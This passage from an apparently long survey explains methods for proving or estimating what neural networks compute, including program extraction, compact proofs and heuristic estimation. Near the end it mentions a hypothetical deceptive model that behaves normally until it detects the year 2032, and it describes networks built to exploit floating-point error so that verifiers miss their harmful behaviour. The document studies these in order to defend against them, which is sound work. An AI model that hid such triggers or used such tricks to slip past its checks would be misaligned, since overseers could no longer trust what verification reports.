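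Comparing the programs with deletion makes that conclusion hard to accept. Setting the same heads to zero gave nearly the same benchmark scores until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. If a model answers as well without a head, we cannot tell from its answers whether a program has captured what the head does. Perplexity is a more sensitive measure, and it was better with programs than with deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and the Llama model. In TinyLlama, it was better only once more than about a quarter of the heads were replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads replaced in TinyLlama mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. If so, the heads replaced later provide better evidence, but the programs fit those heads less well.

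## Can a network be proved equal to a readable rule on every input?

Somani's proof covers 1,280 listed prompts, and Hayes and colleagues' programs match attention heads only on average. But for small networks that reason about family trees and graphs, a proof can cover inputs of any size. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, train such networks and extract a logical formula from each. They then prove that the network computes the formula and that the formula is equivalent to the intended rule. They call the system Neural NP4G.

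Each input is a finite set of objects with properties and relations. In a family, everyone has at most one father and one mother, and nobody is their own ancestor. In a graph, directed edges connect vertices, some of which are red, and no edge leads from a vertex to itself. These conditions define the declared domain, which has no limit on the number of objects. Let N be the trained network, ψ the extracted formula and φ the target rule. The two links are

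N(A, x) = ψ(A, x)

ψ(A, x) = φ(A, x)

for every structure A in the domain and every x in A, where x is one object or a pair of distinct objects, depending on the task. The first equality is the explanation: it states what the network computes, whether or not anyone wanted that. The second compares the explanation with a specification.

### From weights to a formula

The network applies one small circuit, with the same weights and at most 12 hidden neurons, to every object or pair of objects. Each object or pair has four state values, each +1 or −1. In each of one or two rounds, the network gathers information from related objects, passes it through the circuit and thresholds the results to +1 or −1. The gathering operations can check whether any or all related objects have a property, count how many do, up to a cap, or join two relations into a longer one.

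One network learned the rule "has a father". Its gathering step takes a maximum over everyone who could be the person's father. The result is exactly 0 if there is no father, and σ(4) − ½ ≈ 0.482 if there is one, where σ is the sigmoid function. These are the only possible values, however large the family, so the extractor has only two cases to follow through the remaining weights. The extractor uses interval arithmetic, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the exact value always lies between them.

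Without a father, all four state values come out as +1. With a father, the third and fourth become −1. The final score is

ℓ ≈ 2.32 s₁ + 2.32 s₂ − 4.79 s₃ − 7.13 s₄ − 1.16

and the certified intervals are

no father: −8.4355 ≤ ℓ ≤ −8.4354

father: 15.3924 ≤ ℓ ≤ 15.3925

The network answers "yes" when ℓ is zero or more. It therefore answers "yes" exactly when ∃y father(x, y), which reads "there is a y who is the father of x". (This is a proof about exact real arithmetic. In the first case, one value clears its threshold by only 0.0047.)

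In general, the extractor keeps a list of logical conditions, each with a box of intervals. Every input satisfies at least one condition, and whenever an input satisfies a condition, the network's values lie in that condition's box. If the final score has a definite sign in every box, the formula is the "or" of all the conditions whose boxes give a "yes". If some box allows both signs, the extractor stops without producing a formula.

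The network caps the sum at 8, which keeps the number of cases finite. Each counted object adds about 0.482, so 17 of them always reach the cap. The extractor can therefore examine each count from 0 to 16 separately and treat "17 or more" as one case.

### Comparing the formula with the target

To prove the second equality, the checker shows that everything satisfying ψ also satisfies φ, and vice versa. Most of the formulas hold exactly when there are objects that have or lack certain properties and stand in certain relations. A finite check is enough for these formulas.

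If a graph satisfies ψ but not φ, we can delete everything except the objects that make ψ true and the edges that ψ mentions. The smaller graph still satisfies ψ. It still fails φ, because φ can require an edge to be present but never to be absent, so deletions cannot make it true. Any such disagreement therefore also appears in a graph with no more objects than ψ has variables. If ψ describes a path of six edges, it has seven variables, and there are at most 877 × 128 = 112,256 small graphs to check. There are 877 ways to choose which variables refer to the same vertex, and at most 128 ways to colour the vertices red or not.

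Once a circuit passes, it can serve as a fixed component of later ones. Let Rₖ(x, y) mean that a path of one to k edges leads from x to a different vertex y. Hara and Watanabe first obtained a circuit for R₂, used it to learn R₄, and used both to learn R₆. Their target for R₆ was

R₄(x, y) or ∃z [R₄(x, z) and R₂(z, y)]

while the network learned

R₄(x, y) or ∃z [R₂(x, z) and R₄(z, y)]

The two are equivalent because a shortest path of five or six edges can be split after either the second edge or the fourth. The checker substituted the verified definitions of R₂ and R₄ and proved containment in both directions. The exact links could be composed without analysing the weights of the earlier circuits again. Hara and Watanabe also confirmed that the later circuits use their components. They disabled each required component in turn in all 37 accepted circuits that had any, and errors rose every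 time.

### Perfect scores and wrong rules

Hara and Watanabe trained networks for 14 tasks, with ten random starts each, and counted a success only if they could prove both links. They succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and 22 of 40 on the four auxiliary tasks that supply components. Every task had at least one success, but the number ranged from all ten attempts for "has a father" to two for reachability within six edges and one each for "sister" and "brother". The rates for later tasks are conditional on already having the components they need.

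In 18 of the 44 failures, the checker found an input on which the network's rule was wrong. In the other 26, the extractor produced a formula explaining the network, but the comparison with the target could not handle it, usually because the formula included the condition that some relation does not hold.

Twelve of those 26 networks had made no errors on any validation or test data. Hara and Watanabe show that two of the twelve are wrong. One should recognise vertices with exactly one outgoing edge, and the other should recognise vertices with exactly two. Both also require at least one vertex that isn't red, so they give wrong answers when every vertex is red. Each vertex in the random test graphs was red with probability 1/4, so a graph with ten vertices would be all red about once in a million, and a larger graph even less often. More tests of the same kind would have been very unlikely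 to find the error.

The checker did not find it either. It stopped because the formulas combined a count with a condition on colour. The researchers constructed the all-red graphs afterwards by reading the formulas. A third network among the twelve was correct. Its formula had five cases, but four of them required a vertex to be identical to at least five vertices, so they could never occur.

Average accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a network had learned the rule. The ten networks for reachability within six edges were right on 97.6 per cent of test pairs, although only two had learned the rule. Every pair was reachable in the test graphs with 500 vertices, so a program that always answers "yes" would have scored 100 per cent on them.

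### What a weak specification accepts

In another experiment, Hara and Watanabe varied the information available to the checker. They trained 160 very small networks on two rules, one that reverses every edge of a graph and one that makes every edge run both ways. The training data was a single graph with three vertices, which left many rules possible. The checker examined each network every 200 training steps, up to step 600, and training stopped if the checker accepted the network. In half the runs, they added the checker's counterexamples to the training data.

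The exact checker compared the extracted formula with the target on all 16 relevant combinations of edges and colours. The partial checker used only some properties of the target: adding edges to the input must never remove edges from the output, and for the second rule the output must be symmetric. The finite checker compared the network with the target on eight fixed graphs. The table gives results out of ten runs each, with counterexamples fed back.

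| Checker | Reversal: accepted | Reversal: correct | Both ways: accepted | Both ways: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Partial | 10 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Finite | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The partial checker proved the required properties for graphs of every size, but it still accepted eight wrong rules out of ten on the second task. This is unsurprising, because rules that always answer "yes" or always answer "no" also have all of those properties.

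On the second task, training with the finite checker produced 7 correct networks, and training with the exact checker produced 5. With ten runs, this difference may be chance. It may also arise because the checkers returned different counterexamples, and some counterexamples are more useful for training than others. A stronger check makes an accepted network more trustworthy but does not necessarily make training more successful.

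### Programs in a language built for transformers

Neural NP4G's networks are not transformers. For transformers, the closest counterpart to its logic is C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothesis with strong experimental support: a transformer trained on short inputs can learn to handle longer ones on a task if and only if some C-RASP program solves the task. Here is an informal version of a C-RASP program for balanced brackets.

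```
opens  = number of "[" so far
closes = number of "]" so far
bad    = opens < closes
accept = (number of positions so far where bad holds) = 0
         and opens = closes
```

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) built the first automatic verifier for such programs. They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded controllers, where every count becomes a variable that the program updates at each token. To compare two programs, they feed both the same string and use the model checker Kind 2 to try to prove that the two always agree at the end. If the programs do not always agree, Kind 2 can return a string on which they differ.

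This method cannot always give an answer. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one string. They turn a system of equations such as x · y = z into a program that accepts only strings whose counts of the letters x, y and z satisfy the equations. The program accepts some string exactly when the system has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide that for all systems. Equivalence is therefore undecidable too, because a program accepts no strings exactly when it is equivalent to one that always rejects. The result already holds for programs with one count nested inside another, like the bracket program.

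The problem becomes decidable if programs may compare a count, or a sum of counts, with a constant but may not compare two counts with each other. Yang and colleagues prove that this positive fragment is exactly as expressive as fixed-precision transformers. If two programs in the fragment differ, they differ on some string of at most exponential length. Zetzsche and colleagues show that such a string always has a short description, in which each repeated block is written once with the number of repetitions, so a certificate that two programs differ can be short even when the string is very long.

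Jiang and colleagues also search for programs, using simulated annealing, which makes small random changes, keeps improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck. Kind 2 checks each promising candidate, and any counterexample is added to the examples for the next search. Given a reference program, the method found an equivalent program within 300 seconds for 15 of 18 benchmark languages. Verification took between 10 and 91 seconds for each of the 15.

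In a harder setting, where the method receives labelled examples and a partial specification, it succeeded on 11 of the 18. The check proves only that every string these programs accept meets the partial specification, so a program could pass while rejecting valid strings that were not among the examples. The paper nevertheless describes the programs as 100 per cent accurate on all inputs.

A person needs to check the reference programs. The paper's appendix describes one benchmark as the strings with at least one "a", but the program printed for it accepts strings with at least one "b". This may be a misprint, but Kind 2 could not detect such a mistake in a reference program, because the reference defines what counts as correct.

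None of these programs comes from a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on many of the same languages for comparison. For strings made of a block of a's, then b's, then a's, then b's (any of which may be empty), the search found a correct program, but a trained transformer was right on only 66 per cent of short strings and 50 per cent of long ones. A verified program for a language therefore does not describe a network that failed to learn that language.

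### From recurrent networks to Python

Two years earlier, Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) had tried to extract programs automatically. Their method, MIPS, presented in *Opening the AI black box*, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. MIPS looks for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and groups its hidden states into clusters that may stand for bits or whole numbers. It then tabulates how each input moves the network from one cluster to another and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

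In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer bit and the carry bit. The extracted Python program adds the way children learn to at school, but in base two. Overall, MIPS produced a program with perfect test accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples but failed 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. The benchmark left out tasks that the recurrent networks could not learn. MIPS often failed when noise put a few wrong entries in the table, or when the network stored a continuous quantity instead of a discrete one.

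Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, to prove that the extracted program correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. They had only test results to show that the network matched the program. They could easily have proved the match by checking every pair of ten-bit numbers, because there are only 2²⁰, about a million. They tested networks on batches of 65,536 examples, so 16 such batches could have covered every pair.

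They named transformers as a natural next step, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) have since taken that step for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method rewrites a trained transformer as a program in RASP, the family of languages that includes C-RASP, and uses interventions to find a small part of the program that is enough for the task. For transformers that generalise to longer inputs, this smaller program is often simple. The method could supply the link that Jiang and colleagues lack. But the step from the full program to the small one relies on experiments, so a chain that combined the two methods would still have one unproved link.

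### Running the program instead of the network

If a program replaces the network, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, nobody has to prove that the two match. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) takes this approach with VIPER, which turns a neural network that plays a game or controls a machine into a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of some point, to choose an action.

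VIPER lets the current tree play, records the situations it gets into, and asks the network what it would have done in each. It then trains a new tree on all the answers so far, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly. That weight is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward the network expects from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the reward if it first takes action a. The weighting keeps trees small, because they can ignore the network's choices where the choice hardly matters. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for a method without the weighting. It also means that VIPER never aims for equality. A tree can disagree with the network in many situations and still play as well.

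For a simplified Pong in which the player faces a wall, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that scored perfectly in test games. Bastani and colleagues then used Z3 to check whether the tree could ever lose, and found that the paddle sometimes oscillated and missed when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Adding one node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and in each case Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

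The original network did not lose from that starting position. Distillation had introduced a mistake that did not show up in the perfect score. A proof about a distilled program should not be presented as a proof about the network, since here the two behaved differently in a case that mattered for safety. Bastani and colleagues could not say whether the network had other flaws of its own. After the repair, they had a guarantee about the tree, which is enough if the tree runs in place of the network.

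This approach needs a program that can perform the task. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong reads the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the pixels, so other software has to extract those numbers, and the guarantee does not cover that software. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

Later work has extended VIPER and criticised its trees. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts it to settings with several agents. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace the rules behind a single decision in a deep tree but cannot work through the whole computation, and proposes policies they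 can read and edit.

### What a general language model lacks

Exactness in Neural NP4G depends on a restricted architecture, a target known in advance and a logic in which the checker can compare formulas.

The architecture is the largest obstacle. In Neural NP4G, irrelevant objects contribute exactly zero to a maximum or a count, however many there are. In a language model, softmax gives every earlier token some weight, and many small contributions can add up, which is how a long list diluted the bracket signal in Gao and colleagues' model. Checking a few cases therefore no longer covers inputs of every length.

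Hara and Watanabe also trained their networks so that rules would be easy to extract. They penalised values close to a threshold and removed connections, aiming at first for ten inputs per neuron. Ten inputs with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations. If each of the 768 entries in GPT-2's residual stream had only two possible values, there would be about 10²³¹ combinations, but the entries actually vary continuously. Somani inserts program heads into a GPT-2-sized model, which restores some discreteness but changes the model.

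Most of what people want from a language model has no known target, since nobody can write a formula for an honest or helpful answer, though a formula is easy to write for narrow behaviours such as closing a quotation. The first equality doesn't need a target. An extractor could return a formula for a behaviour that nobody had specified, and a person could look for mistakes in it, as Hara and Watanabe did with the all-red graphs. Their success rates may overstate how well this would work, though, because they used the target to decide when to continue training and which version of a network to keep.

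Undecidability matters less in practice, because a deployed model's inputs have a maximum length. For strings of up to n tokens, Zetzsche and colleagues show how to rewrite any C-RASP program in the decidable fragment, with the program's size growing only polynomially with n. The check can still take too much time or memory. Hara and Watanabe allowed each extraction 30 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, and 34 of their 294 checks ran out of time or memory, on circuits with at most a dozen hidden neurons.

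## Can one proof about the original weights replace the chain?

Most of the systems so far build something simpler than the network and then have to show that the two match. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead prove a lower bound on how often the original weights give the right answer. They use an explanation of the network only to make the proof shorter than a check of every input.

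Their theorems have the form

average of f(correct answer, M(x)) over D ≥ b

where M is the trained network, D is a distribution of inputs and f is a score. In their experiments, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

The proof has two parts. One is a procedure C that computes a number from a network's weights. The other is a general argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running C on the trained weights gives b. A verified validator for a compiler is also split into a procedure and a general argument about it. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations C needs, because the general argument doesn't get longer as the network grows.

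The explanation guides the design of C. C closely examines the parts of the network that matter according to the explanation and assumes the most harmful values for the rest, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the explanation is wrong, C assumes the most harmful values for parts the network relies on, and b comes out low. But b is still a true bound, because the general argument holds for all weights.

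### The largest of four numbers

The test model is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starts. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 39, 40, 39, 39 the 40 gets about 53 per cent of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

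The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy, takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and needs no explanation.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Let m be the largest number in a sequence and w any wrong answer. The gap between their logits is

Σᵢ aᵢ(cᵢ + u)

where aᵢ is the attention weight on position i, cᵢ is how much copying the number at that position favours m over w, and u is the same quantity for the direct path. (The weights sum to one, so u can go inside the sum.) Each aᵢ equals e^(sᵢ)/Z, where sᵢ is an attention score and Z is a positive number shared by all positions. The gap therefore has the same sign as

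Σᵢ e^(sᵢ)(cᵢ + u)

Once we fix the largest number and the last one, each term depends only on the number at its own position. (It also depends slightly on the position itself, and the proof deals with this by assuming the worst order.)

In the sequence 12, 40, 3, 25, either the 12 or the 3 contributes the smaller term for each wrong answer, and replacing the other number with that one cannot raise the sum. So if the model answers 40 on both 12, 40, 12, 25 and 3, 40, 3, 25, it must also answer 40 on the original sequence. C therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose the three, and C can compute each number's contributions once and reuse them. This "cubic" proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running every sequence, and certifies an accuracy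 of 95.31 per cent.

To use fewer operations than the cube of the vocabulary size, C must stop checking every triple and rely on more of the explanation. Since numbers well below the largest get very little attention, C can treat each of them as if its effect were as harmful as the worst among them. The proof then takes about 2²¹ operations, but the certified accuracy falls to 70.2 per cent.

Even that figure depends on C rearranging terms before it minimises them. Suppose C has to find the minimum of −y + (y + z), where y runs from 0 to 10 and z from −0.1 to 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1. Minimising the two parts separately gives −10.1, because it sets y to 10 in the first part and to 0 in the second. If C first moves the second part's average dependence on y into the first part, the y's cancel and the answer is −0.1. The rearrangement is valid for any weights, but it helps only when the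 second part depends mostly on y. Without the rearrangement, the certified accuracy is 34.9 per cent for about the same amount of computation.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the rearrangement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores reduced to their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
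| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last two proofs use more of the explanation but don't reduce the overall computation, because Gross and colleagues found no faster way to handle the copying step. Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs that reduce the attention scores to one pattern, though, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fit the pattern better. This supports their proposal to grade explanations by the proofs they make possible, although the relation is loose (the clearest trend explains about 41 per cent of the variation).

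The gain over brute force is far larger for longer inputs. For inputs of 20 numbers, running the model on every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified an average of 88.4 per cent.

Sampling is still a better way to measure average accuracy. For a model that is right 99.5 per cent of the time, testing a few thousand random sequences would usually be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its accuracy is above 99 per cent. The proof adds a guarantee for each certified sequence, which holds even if an adversary chooses among them. But in the four-number task, the cubic proof fails to certify about 787,000 sequences on average, while the model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

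### Small remainders with no pattern

The explanation of the attention scores is very accurate. In the table of scores for every pair of numbers, the main pattern (larger numbers score higher, whatever the last number is) is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the network stores this table as a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out is part of the computation a shorter proof has to avoid. Gross and colleagues tried reducing each matrix to its own main pattern and bounding what remained. Their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the certified accuracy too low to be useful.

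Suppose 1,000 remainders each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit gap. If the signs are effectively random, the total is typically about 0.3, which is too small to reverse a gap of 1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule that out. The obvious way to do so is to add up the remainders, but then the proof is no longer short. The Lipschitz bounds for stacked layers became useless for much the same reason.

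Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, better AI provers will not solve the problem, because often there will be no short proof to find.

### An MLP layer as a sum of rectangles

The four-number model has no MLP layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, using a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent a number a by cos(ka) and sin(ka), for a few values of k that are multiples of 2π/59. Averaging the representations of a and b produces a wave with the angle k(a + b)/2, and the MLP layer then has to double the angle. Researchers had run the layer on all 59² pairs and knew that it doubled the angle, but they didn't know how.

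Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a phase φᵢ. It computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)), up to a scale factor, and adds a multiple of cos(kc + 2φᵢ) of this to the logit of each answer c. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an area, with one rectangle per neuron:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

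The error in such an approximation depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is. Yip and colleagues set aside a linear part of the ReLU that integrates to zero, and the remaining curve has a slope of at most 2 for every a, b and c. One pass over the neurons therefore bounds the error for all inputs, without running the layer on any of them. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in 150 other models.

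This result is weaker than the theorem about the largest number. It bounds an integration error instead of the share of right answers, and it counts as "non-vacuous" if the error is smaller than the quantity being approximated. The formula is also an approximation, because it keeps only each neuron's main frequency. For most neurons, that frequency accounts for more than 96 per cent of the variation in the input. To prove anything about the original weights, one must also bound what the formula leaves out.

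These are still toy models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, and Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, introduces them as a benchmark for interpretability. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale, and think the answer depends largely on whether anyone can understand larger models faithfully enough.

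### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, drew a different lesson from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof has to bound every interaction between a network's parts, including those incidental to the behaviour. ARC proposes assuming no structure except where someone has pointed it out, and revising the conclusion if more turns up. For example, there is no known reason for π to favour any digit, so the best guess is that a tenth of its digits are 0, though proving this is much harder.

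For the 1,000 remainders, this approach gives an estimated total of 0 instead of a worst case of 10. ARC's Gabriel Wu applied it to the largest-number model, roughly following the cubic proof but estimating the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. But unlike those bounds, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

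A heuristic explanation has no proof length, so ARC measures its quality in bits of surprise. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, this is 256 bits of surprise, one for each case. An explanation that says only that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits, since an OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Adding that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half lengthens the explanation to 23 bits but leaves no surprise. The explanation's length and the remaining surprise correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are in bits, so they can be added.

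ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a more practical target. With the same computing time, an estimate derived from the weights should be at least as accurate, on average, as one from random samples. Producing the estimate may involve running the network on some inputs, but the estimate can't rely on the assumption that the network will behave similarly on the rest.

A method that beats random sampling would matter most for rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests that contain no sign of that year would never reveal the problem. Wu and Hilton (2024) had already studied how to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

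ARC's main result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks the distribution of values through the network instead of individual inputs. If a neuron's input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average ReLU output can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The method passes means and covariances from layer to layer. For more accuracy, it adds higher-order statistics that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

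In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. For events this rare, sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero.

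Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed depth and small enough errors, their method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and concerns the average error over randomly chosen weights.

Results for trained networks are much more modest. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, including recurrent ones trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 parameters, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. It roughly matched the efficiency of sampling for one with 32 parameters, but not for one with 432. ARC understood some of the 432-parameter network's neurons well enough to design a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent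 for the trained one. But it had no adequate way to handle the errors in its approximations, so it could not turn this understanding into a good estimate. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, published in August, Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

### What an estimate does not guarantee

An estimator that is accurate on average over random networks can still be inaccurate for a particular network, and a trained network is not random. Training could give all 1,000 remainders the same sign on one rare kind of input. Their total on that input would then be 10, the kind of failure a safety auditor is looking for, but an estimator based on random signs would give such a total almost no probability.

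ARC answers that such an arrangement must have a cause and that a better explanation would include it, but someone still has to find that cause. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC says that an estimator built on heuristic assumptions "could have terrible performance" if those assumptions fail. He also reports that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate. Since the structure in finished weights could in principle be impossible to find with any practical analysis, ARC plans to watch it form during training.

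The estimate also depends on the explanation being accurate. ARC compares an estimator to a proof verifier, since both take a formal statement and an argument about it, but it does not require estimators to detect false explanations the way a verifier rejects invalid proofs. It relies instead on the procedure for producing explanations to be accurate on average. In a heuristic estimate, a false explanation can therefore make a dangerous network look safe, whereas in a compact proof it can only weaken the bound.

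### Compared with a chain of artifacts

| | Chain | Compact proof | Heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one has to trust | The checker for each link, and the match between their domains and measures | The general argument and the program that computes the bound | The explanation, and the assumption that it misses no important structure |
| What a reader learns | A rule the network follows on the declared domain, and how it does so if the links also relate internals | A minimum score for the network | A best guess at an average or a probability |
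| Usual failure | One link has no proof, or covers too few inputs | The bound is too low to be useful | The number is wrong, possibly with no warning |

ARC's estimates are the furthest from an explanation people can read. The explanation behind an estimate may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because it is meant for an algorithm to use.

For claims about outputs, one compact proof can replace the three links from the network to a distilled program P. Let the score f be 1 when the network's answer matches P(x) and 0 when it does not. The bound b then applies to the share of inputs on which the original network agrees with P, with no surrogate or circuit in between. The result for the largest of four numbers is already a theorem of this kind, where P is `max(tokens)`. Such a proof guarantees a rate of agreement instead of agreement on every input, and it does not replace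 the link from the program to a sentence.

Attention and copying don't appear in the theorem, so a reader who wants to know how the network works has to read the proof. Pessimal ablation gives better evidence of mechanism than setting components to zero or an average, because the explained part has to produce the right answer even when everything else is at its most harmful. But it doesn't rule out a bypass, another route that can produce the right answer without the explained part. Suppose the explained part favours the right answer by 10, and another route usually favours it by 4 but could oppose it by 4. The proof succeeds with a margin of 6, but the other route would usually still give the right answer if the explained part were removed.

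A high bound alone also doesn't show understanding, because running the network on every input gives the best possible bound without explaining anything. Anyone who uses compact proofs to grade explanations therefore also has to limit the length of the proofs. When part of a network is hard to explain, C can compute that part exactly, as it does for the copying step, but this makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues estimate how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters in the parts it treats as black boxes. The count is about a billion for running every sequence and about 16,000 for the cubic proof.

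## Is the network that was proved the network that runs?

Somani's proof about quotation marks uses exact fractions, and Hara and Watanabe's proofs use exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. It also runs from an exported file, on particular hardware, inside software that prepares its inputs. A correct proof can therefore describe a slightly different system from the one people use. Somani says that his proofs cover an exported exact circuit and that he relies on tests to show that the running model matches it.

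### The order of a sum

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums of this kind to show that order matters:

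(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

The exact sum is 1. Suppose the logit for the double quotation mark minus the logit for the single one equals this sum minus 0.5. One order of addition gives a difference of −0.5 and the other gives 0.5, so the network outputs different marks for the same prompt.

Each neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. A single processor core may add them one by one, while a graphics chip adds them in groups and then adds the subtotals. The order can change with the hardware, the software library, and the number of inputs processed at once. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), some software picks its algorithm at run time, and ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not record the order of operations.

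Ordinary networks seldom add numbers as large as 2²⁴, and their 32-bit rounding errors are tiny. As with a surrogate's errors, rounding can change a decision only if its effect on the gap is at least as large as the margin. But some margins are small. In Hara and Watanabe's "has a father" network, one internal value clears its threshold by only 0.0047. That is ample in 32 bits, but in the 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.0039 apart, so three roundings of numbers that size towards the threshold could reverse the result. Language models make a decision at every token, so near-ties are likely somewhere in a long text, and one changed token changes the input to every later step.

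### Verified networks that behaved otherwise

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness claims about an existing trained network. They also built networks that led another verifier to wrong conclusions. Szász and colleagues recount that in 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers rely on.

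Szász and colleagues then made networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. With the same weights, one of them classified 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on four such networks, and every configuration missed the harmful behaviour in at least two. These verifiers may be sound in theory, because they correctly bound the exact result, but they are unsound in practice because the deployed result can fall outside that bound.

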